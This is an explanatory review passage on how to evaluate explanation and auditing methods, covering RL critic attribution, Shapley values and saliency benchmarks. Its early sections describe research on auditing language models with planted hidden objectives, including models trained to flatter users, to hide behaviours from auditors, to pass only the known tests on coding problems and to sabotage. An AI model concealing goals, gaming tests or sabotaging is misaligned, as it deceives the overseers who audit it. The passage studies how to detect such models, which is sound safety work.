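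Marks and colleagues' model is the closest to the earlier cases because it was trained partly through reward. If researchers had a critic from that stage of training, they could compare the critic's estimates for the same recipe with and without chocolate, much as Naderi and colleagues compared game states with and without a diamond. The auditing game instead tests whether an investigator can discover the model's hidden objective.

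### AuditBench: 56 models and interchangeable tools

Auditors can't learn which tools work in general from one model with one objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering the user, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and expressing scepticism about specific laws on AI. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the versions received different kinds of training against disclosing the behaviour, one more effective than the other.

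The auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and the researchers give it one extra tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. With 16 runs per model, each tool gets 896 attempts.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
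| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer someone else has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
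| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three techniques helped only when a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. On its own, the agent often did not use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

The five tools that read or alter the model's internals helped less. On document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, the agent did nearly 4 points worse with them.

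The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool, plain-text continuation, scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall score was 58.0% and all four groups are the same size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. Much of this tool's success may come from recovering the training material, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce similar documents when asked to continue plain text.

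Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder turned up features about programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low score therefore doesn't show that the tool gave wrong information, as with the people who misread charts in Ms. Pac-Man. The same tool helped with another model, which was sceptical of AI laws, where the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder.

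The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so a program given the list of 14 behaviours could always name the same ten and score 71%, higher than any tool scored, without examining a model. The agents didn't have the list, but the example shows that the score needs a check for false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such a check. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

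A model may also fail to show its planted behaviour clearly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B, and only 7 passed a test they had fixed in advance. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did. Still, missing a behaviour counts as an auditor's failure only if the model has that behaviour.

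### Asking a second model what the activations mean

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the AuditBench tools. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers insert activations from the model under investigation into the oracle's processing and ask, for example, what the model's goal is. They trained the oracle on about a million examples of tasks such as judging from activations whether a text was positive or predicting the surrounding words. None of these examples came from a model with a planted secret.

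In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, the models followed coded instructions that they wouldn't reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. The oracle matched or beat the best methods based on prompting alone on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

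This is a real improvement, but at 21% the oracle was still usually wrong about the word. The researchers warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because it never learned to express doubt. An auditor who doesn't know the secret may find a wrong answer just as plausible as a right one.

### Scoring a tool by the predictions it improves

When a behaviour arises in ordinary training, auditors have no planted answer to check their explanation against. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead edit the prompt and measure how the behaviour changes. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function that returns a random number from 2 to 11, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared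 in only 1 of 30 answers.

An automated pipeline collects many such cases and turns each edit into a claim, such as "renaming the inputs would change the answer". The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. A tool's score is how much more accurate the predictor's estimates are when it can also consult the tool.

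The researchers tested activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary words. None improved the predictions for either model they studied. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result.

The tools' outputs usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the claim that one caused the other. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs included this causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In a model with a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active although nothing in the prompt mentions it, but in the code example the cause was already in the prompt, so the predictor could read it without a tool.

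The tools may have failed here because the behaviours are natural, or because the task changed from discovering an unknown behaviour to judging whether a particular edit would affect a known one. Giving the predictor similar claims about planted behaviours would help separate these explanations. The study also excluded tools that alter activations, because using one is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast.

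### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Most of the planted behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small range of material. Ordinary training uses far more varied data, so a tool that finds planted behaviours may be detecting traces that behaviours learned in ordinary training don't leave.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves marks in a model's activations. They ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, subtracted the originals' activations from those of the fine-tuned models, and averaged the differences over the first few words. When they added this average back while a model was writing, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, a model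 trained on false facts about baking started a text about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, against 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to whatever its training examples have in common. Adding unrelated text to the training data greatly weakened the traces, though in some models it also weakened the planted belief. The models in the activation-oracle tests were trained with this precaution, and general conversation made up 90% of the training data for the secret-word models.

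Later work suggests that mixing in unrelated data isn't a dependable precaution. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed each behaviour about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the unrelated data made the behaviour much harder to find in two, made it much easier in two, and hardly changed the result in four.

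Even when behaviours were equally strong, how easily they were found depended heavily on the training method. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating a directly trained model's answers. Behaviours that the researchers had built into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural one might arise, were also among the hardest to find, at 10.8%. This supports the objection that planted behaviours are often too easy to find. But the models were very small and the behaviours harmless, such as a preference for Italian food, so the numbers may not hold for a large model with a dangerous aim.

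Narrow fine-tuning can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that others had trained to use a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. These models had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no", and they gave no reasons when asked. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words (a correlation of 0.76). An auditor who fails to find a behaviour in a damaged model might therefore have found it in an undamaged one.

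Sheshadri and colleagues accept that AuditBench's narrow fine-tuning may make its models easier to audit, and recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways. This reduces the risk of relying on a tool that works on only one kind of planted behaviour, but nobody knows which kind is most like a natural one. Testing on natural behaviours is more direct. Anthropic's agents found unexpected behaviour in Claude 4 before its release, so they can find some natural behaviours, but this result doesn't show how many they miss.

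Kane and colleagues tested for a suspected behaviour by briefly training a model on blatant examples of it while letting only a small share of the model's adjustable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. The method distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on. It also worked on Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations. Training 5% of the weights brought out nearly as much distress as training all of them, while unrelated habits, such as answering in Greek, needed at least 25%.

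In a third test, Qwen3.6-35B learned to claim falsely that it had run code much more easily than it learned to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. An earlier search had found prompts that triggered only the false claims. This comparison is less clean than the one with Greek, because the model's makers probably trained it against anger and drug advice, which could also have slowed its learning of those two behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often their method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also needs examples of the behaviour in question, so auditors can use it only to confirm a suspicion they already have.

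## Scoring an attribution, and what a correct score shows

A value attribution gives amounts for several reward sources, so it can be right about some and wrong about others, whereas auditors in an auditing game either find the hidden objective or miss it. Researchers need a rule for turning the errors in an attribution into a score. They also have to decide what to compare the amounts with, because what a trained critic has learned about rewards can differ from the rewards its environment gives.

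Take the coin-and-gem walk and add a lamp that pays nothing. At the start, the exact component values are 2 for the coin, 8.1 for the gem and 0 for the lamp, a total of 10.1. Suppose the trained critic outputs only 9.1. Its output falls to 2 when an experimenter edits out the gem and to 7.1 when the experimenter edits out the coin, but doesn't change without the lamp. The critic therefore seems to count 2 for the coin and 7.1 for the gem. Three methods give these attributions:

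| Attribution | Coin | Gem | Lamp | Average error against the environment | Average error against the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 7.1 | 2 | 0 | 3.73 | 3.4 |

C is badly wrong about both the planted rewards and the critic. B matches the planted rewards exactly but misdescribes the critic. A developer who wants to know why the critic's estimate is too low needs A, which shows that the critic undervalues the gem, while someone who wants to know what the agent will collect needs B.

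The difference between an attribution and the exact value has two parts, the explanation's error and the critic's error:

attribution − exact value = (attribution − critic's amount) + (critic's amount − exact value)

For the gem, A gives −1 = 0 − 1, so the whole difference is the critic's error. B gives 0 = 1 − 1, so its perfect score against the environment comes from two errors that cancel. C gives −6.1 = −5.1 − 1, so most of the difference is the explanation's error.

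The deviation measure in Cliffworld captured only the critic's error, because the components were the critic's own outputs. A post-hoc method can add its own error, and a single comparison with exact values can't separate the two.

### What each score misses

An average error can hide a serious mistake among many easy answers. If the walk had 97 more worthless objects and C correctly gave each of them 0, C's average error against the critic would fall from 3.4 to 0.10, even though C would still swap the coin and the gem. Reporting the error for each source, or at least the largest error, avoids this.

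A ranking score measures only whether the order is correct. A and B both put the gem first, the coin second and the lamp last, so both pass. An attribution of 4.6 for the gem and 4.5 for the coin would also pass, even though it is far from either reference.

All three attributions give the lamp 0, so they all get a perfect score for false credit to decoys. This score can't detect credit that a method moves from one real source to another. It also penalises a correct attribution if the critic actually depends on the lamp.

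The sum check gives the strangest result, because it fails B but passes C, which is much further from the critic. A and C each add up to 9.1, the critic's output, so both pass. B adds up to 10.1 and correctly fails, since it doesn't describe this critic.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes another common test, in which researchers remove the features, states or data that an explanation identifies as critical and check whether the agent performs much worse. In the reverse version, they remove the uncritical ones and expect little change.

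On the walk, the agent has only one way to go, so it would collect the coin and the gem even if researchers hid both from its input. Its performance wouldn't change, and the test would give every attribution the same score. Measuring the critic's output instead would show that C is wrong, because removing C's top source, the coin, lowers the output by only 2, while removing the gem lowers it by 7.1. It still couldn't separate A from B, because the gem is the top source in both.

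Predicting behaviour can be a stricter test, depending on the question. Anyone can predict the agent's next move on this walk without an explanation. Predicting the critic's output after someone removes the gem is harder. A predicts 2, B predicts 1 and C predicts 7.1, so only A is right. But a method that calculated its 7.1 by making this edit would be certain to predict the result. A fair test therefore uses edits the method hasn't tried, such as removing the coin and the gem together.

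### What the edit assumes

The reference of 7.1 for the gem comes from an edit, so it is only as good as the edit's assumptions. One is that the gem acts alone. Suppose instead that the critic counts 4.1 for a gem by itself and another 3 when the lamp stands beside it:

| Objects in view | Critic's output |
|---|---|
| Coin, gem and lamp | 9.1 |
| Coin and lamp | 2 |
| Coin and gem | 6.1 |
| Coin only | 2 |

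Removing only the gem would not reveal its interaction with the lamp, because the output still falls from 9.1 to 2. But removing the lamp now lowers the output by 3, and the separate effects of removing the coin, gem and lamp add up to 12.1, more than the whole estimate. If the gem and the lamp share their joint effect of 3 equally, as under the Shapley formula, the gem gets 5.6 and the lamp 1.5. A's average error against the critic would then be 1.

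Another assumption is that the agent would behave the same way without the gem. Suppose a side path leads to a pearl with a discounted value of 3, and the agent ignores it because the gem is worth more. Without the gem, the agent would go for the pearl, so an accurate critic's output would fall by 5.1 instead of 8.1. An experimenter who took this fall as the gem's share would wrongly conclude that the critic undervalues the gem by 3. The error arises because component values measure the rewards the agent collects under its current behavior, which removing the gem can change.

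Finally, an edit can change only the network's input. Removing a gem hidden round a corner leaves the critic's input and output unchanged. If the critic recognises the place by its floor, editing the floor would lower the output, but wouldn't show that the floor matters because of the gem. Showing that would require retraining without the gem's reward, as with the diamond in Crafter.

### Explaining an outcome or a prediction

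*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) draws a distinction similar to the one between the environment and the critic. It divides credit among state features, the separate pieces of information in the agent's input, using the Shapley formula that Li and colleagues applied to actions. How the credit is divided depends on what someone wants to explain.

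An outcome explanation measures how real expected reward would change if the agent had to act in this state without knowing some of the features. A prediction explanation measures how an estimate of that reward would change if the estimator didn't know them. The paper also covers a third target, the probability that the agent chooses a particular action.

The paper's clearest example is a game of tic-tac-toe in which the agent and its opponent both play perfectly. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected reward is zero in every state. In one position, the agent will lose unless it blocks the opponent in the bottom centre square. The outcome explanation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that didn't know about them might fail to block. The prediction explanation gives every square zero credit, because the estimate is zero whatever the board looks like. Both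 are correct, but anyone who took the prediction explanation as an account of how the agent plays would think the threat didn't matter.

In another example, a car reads a sign at each of two junctions, and each sign gives a direction and a distance. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the destination has a reward of 10. At the first junction, either turn leads to the destination in two moves, so both have a value of 8. At the second, the correct choice has a value of 9, and the wrong one takes the car off the map and has a value of −1.

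| | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|
| First junction, outcome | 0 | 0 |
| First junction, prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction, outcome | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second junction, prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The outcome credit at the first junction is zero because both turns are equally good. At the second, a car that chose at random would average 4, and either part of the sign alone raises this to 9, so the difference of 5 is split between them. For the predictions, an estimator with no information would output 8.5, the average of the two junctions. The sign lowers this by 0.5 at the first junction and raises it by 0.5 at the second.

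Like A, a prediction explanation is about the critic, and like B, an outcome explanation is about what really happens. But neither is a value attribution, because both credit information rather than rewards. On the walk, the agent has only one possible move at each step, so an outcome explanation would give every feature zero credit, even though the agent is about to collect rewards worth 10.1.

### What agreement with exact Shapley values shows

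Researchers can calculate Shapley values exactly in a small environment, but they first have to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. This choice can determine whether a decoy gets credit, so exact Shapley values are not necessarily a ground truth.

Suppose the lamp is present exactly when the gem is, and the gem is present in half of all states. Ignoring the coin, suppose also that the critic uses only the gem, and outputs 7.1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. If neither the gem nor the lamp is known, the best guess of the critic's output is the average, 3.55.

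The conditional approach fills in an unknown feature from states that match the known ones. The lamp's presence implies the gem's, so the two are equally informative and each gets about 1.78. The marginal approach fills in unknown features from states picked at random, regardless of what is known. Knowing that the lamp is there then doesn't help fill in the gem, so the lamp gets 0 and the gem gets 3.55.

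Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach because the marginal one can query a network about impossible states, such as a lamp without a gem, where its output may be meaningless. They add that networks tend to use every available feature to some degree, so irrelevant features are rare. Their choice is reasonable, but a decoy test would give the conditional approach a lower score for crediting the lamp, even though the calculation is exactly right by its own definition.

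Under either approach, the credits add up to 3.55, which is the critic's output of 7.1 minus its average output. In states without the gem, they add up to −3.55. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's prediction credit averages zero over the states the agent visits. Averaging these credits over a whole run would therefore make the gem, the lamp and every other feature look equally unimportant.

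Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because every extra feature doubles the number of combinations. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained networks to estimate the values instead. They tested these networks on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could also calculate the exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 0.1. The estimates were less accurate when one network learned from another's approximations, because the errors carried over.

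The paper's largest version of the game has 36 features and at least 280 billion states, far too many for an exact check, so the paper could show only that training stabilized reliably. It notes that a low training error here may mean that the network has learned to explain another network's approximations rather than the true values.

The sum check doesn't help here either, because the method makes its estimates add up by spreading any shortfall equally over the features. In the walk, with zero as the starting point, raw estimates of 1.9 for the coin, 6.3 for the gem and 0 for the lamp would add up to 8.2, 0.9 short of the critic's 9.1. The correction adds 0.3 to each, giving 2.2, 6.6 and 0.3. The total now matches the critic's, but the lamp gets credit although it contributes nothing, and the average error against the critic has risen from 0.30 to 0.33.

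Close agreement with exact Shapley values shows that a method has calculated the chosen quantity accurately, but not that the quantity means what a reader thinks it means. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning. They give an example from their own 2023 paper, in which they accidentally swapped the contributions of the agent's two coordinates in the Taxi game and interpreted the swapped numbers. They later judged that the interpretation was partly right but had considered only some of the interactions between features.

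### When a network ignores the planted evidence

Researchers have debated the same problem for graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. They often plant a small shape in a graph, make the correct label depend on it, and score an explanation by how well it picks out that shape. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for such explanations, cautions that, depending on how researchers collected the supposedly correct explanation, it may be unclear whether the model used it in its decision. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* states the objection more bluntly in its title, and its published code runs three experiments on graphs, named infection, community and saturation.

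*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes a case where the planted shape is a "house", a triangle on top of a square. The house leads to the right label in nearly all cases, but so does the triangle or the square alone. A network could therefore have learned to detect only the triangle. An explanation that highlighted only the triangle would then be faithful to the network, but it would score lower for leaving out the rest of the house.

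The paper proposes searching for the smallest shape that leads a particular network to its prediction and treating that shape as the correct answer. This ties the answer to the network, but a network may use more evidence than it needs, so the smallest sufficient shape could still be the wrong reference.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanation methods on three datasets, both by how well the highlighted parts matched the planted shapes and by whether those parts were necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two sets of scores had a strong positive correlation, so planted answers can be a good guide, at least where the network has learned the intended rule.

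Two references can produce highly correlated rankings and still put different methods first. The environment's ranking of the three attributions on the walk is B, A, C, and the critic's is A, B, C. If we added ten more methods, all ranked below C and in the same order on both lists, the correlation would be close to 1. The top method would still differ, and a developer usually wants to know which method is best.

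### Random explanations and scrambled networks

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless explanation would get. *GInX-Eval* (2023) therefore scores three artificial explanations alongside those from the real methods. One is random, one is the planted ground truth, and one inverts the ground truth, so an importance of 0.9 becomes 0.1.

A simple control for the walk is to split the critic's 9.1 equally, giving each object 3.03. The average error of this split against the critic is 2.71, lower than C's 3.4. A method that can't beat an equal split gives no useful information about the amounts. For rankings, a random guess picks the largest of three sources a third of the time and gets the whole order right a sixth of the time.

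Another control is to scramble the network's weights. If B's method simply reads the reward rule and simulates the agent's route, this control would reveal it, because the method would still give 2, 8.1 and 0 as long as the route stayed the same.

Huber, Limmer and André ran this check on five kinds of saliency map in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), using 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. They randomised the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and measured how much the maps changed.

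Most of the methods passed, but the maps from Noise Sensitivity changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which affects the agent's decision most directly. Noise Sensitivity combined the changes in the Q-values of all actions. When the researchers made it consider only the chosen action, its maps became much more sensitive to the output layer.

The check can also raise a false alarm. One of the three similarity measures suggested that maps from LIME, a method that divides the image into patches, hardly changed after the scrambling, but the other two did not. The first measure responds to edges, and LIME uses the same patches before and after the scrambling, so the measure was probably detecting the outlines of the patches.

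Passing the check shows only that an explanation depends on the weights, so a method that used them in completely the wrong way would also pass. Huber and colleagues therefore added a second test. They started with a fully obscured image and uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the map is good, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly.

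The results depended heavily on how they obscured the image. In Ms. Pac-Man, they measured how well maps from Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one patch at a time, identified the pixels behind the Q-value:

| Type of map | Score with black pixels | Score with random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same maps were far better than random in one version of the test and worse than random in the other. When the researchers made the maps with grey patches instead, the score with random pixels rose to 2.98, and the score with black pixels fell to about the level of a random map. The test partly measured how closely its way of hiding pixels matched the one used to make the maps.

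The results also depended on which output the researchers measured. Occlusion Sensitivity did best on the Q-value, which includes how good the situation is whatever the agent does. Another method, SARFA, did best on the advantage, which measures how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives. None of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at highlighted the game's score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. Both results make sense, because the display indicates how well the game is going but gives little reason to prefer one action to another.

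In two of the games, Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map got the highest score for the advantage when the test used random pixels. The leads were small (0.40 to 0.38 and 0.89 to 0.87), so this doesn't show that random maps are better. But without the random maps for comparison, readers might have taken 0.38 and 0.87 as signs of success.

Researchers also need to train several critics from different random seeds, because another critic trained on the same rewards might undervalue the coin instead of the gem. If a method's error stays low across critics with different faults, its attributions probably reflect the critics, whereas attributions of 2, 8.1 and 0 for every critic probably reflect the environment.

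### Why reasonable criteria disagree

Even with good controls, two sensible criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this for several standard scores, including comprehensiveness, which measures how far the output falls without the chosen features, and sufficiency, which measures how close the output stays to its original value with only those features.

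The walk can show how this happens. Suppose the agent also carries a map on which the gem is marked, and the critic adds 7.1 if it sees either the gem or the mark. One explanation names only the gem and the other names only the coin:

| Explanation | Output without the named object | Output with only the named object |
|---|---|---|
| Gem | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Coin | 7.1 | 2 |

The coin scores higher on comprehensiveness, because removing the gem doesn't change the estimate while the mark remains, but the gem scores higher on sufficiency, because the gem alone produces most of the estimate. Both scores are measured correctly, but they test different claims, and "the gem is important" could mean either one.

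The paper analyses eight criteria and argues that most of their disagreement arises because they test different claims. Some test whether the amounts in an explanation match changes in the output. Others test whether the output depends on the chosen features, or whether those features are enough to produce it. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't determine which claim to test, so the paper says evaluators should state their choice and justify it by the explanation's purpose.

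Its main example is a bank that has to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The Shapley formula assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries. Correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

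The paper considers only explanations that score or select input features, but its advice also applies to value attributions. A developer repairing a critic should compare an attribution with the critic, while an operator forecasting what the agent will collect should compare it with the environment.

### How researchers usually evaluate explanations

Published work on explaining reinforcement learning has no common framework for making this choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreement even on how to classify the methods. The survey sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. It places reward decomposition among the explanations of actions and has no separate category for value estimates. It also notes that methods based on counterfactual changes to the input are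 under-represented. Such methods provide the kind of evidence needed to tell A from B.

Cheng and colleagues divide evaluation into studies with people and numerical tests of faithfulness. Removal is the most common numerical test. Many researchers show people a visualisation and ask whether it helps. One well-known study of saliency videos surveyed 31 students. Huber and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no earlier study that had used numerical tests to compare the faithfulness of different saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents. Published studies use different targets, games and scores, so their results are hard to compare even when each is sound.

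### A test procedure

The following procedure keeps the critic's errors apart from the explanation's and includes the controls that a score needs:

1. State the claim before running anything. Say whether the attribution describes the agent's future rewards or the critic's calculation, and specify any baseline it depends on.
2. Plant at least two reward sources of different sizes and several decoys. Let some decoys usually appear with a reward source and others appear independently. Include episodes in which each source appears without the others, and a few cases where the right answer is "undetermined".
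3. Train at least five critics from different random seeds. Train further critics with one reward set to zero, so that a former source becomes a decoy.
4. Calculate the exact component values of each agent's policy and compare their total with the critic's output. This gives the critic's error before any explanation is involved.
5. Edit the objects one at a time and in pairs, using more than one replacement for each. If the effects of a pair don't add up, report the interaction instead of forcing it into separate shares. Check the results against similar states from real play.
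6. Run the method on the trained critics and on copies with scrambled weights. Score a random attribution, an equal split, and the correct amounts assigned to the wrong sources in the same way.
7. Report the error against the environment and the error against the critic separately, with the largest error for any source, the credit given to decoys and the variation between seeds.
8. Use the attributions to predict the critic's output after edits that neither the method nor the experimenter has tried. Fix the predictions before making the edits.

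The two errors from step 7 are most useful together. If both are low, the critic is accurate and the method describes it well. If the error is low against the critic but high against the environment, as with A, the method has exposed a fault in the critic. The opposite pattern, as with B, suggests that the method has described the environment without examining the network. If both errors are high, as with C, the method is wrong, unless step 5 found interactions that no list of separate amounts could describe.
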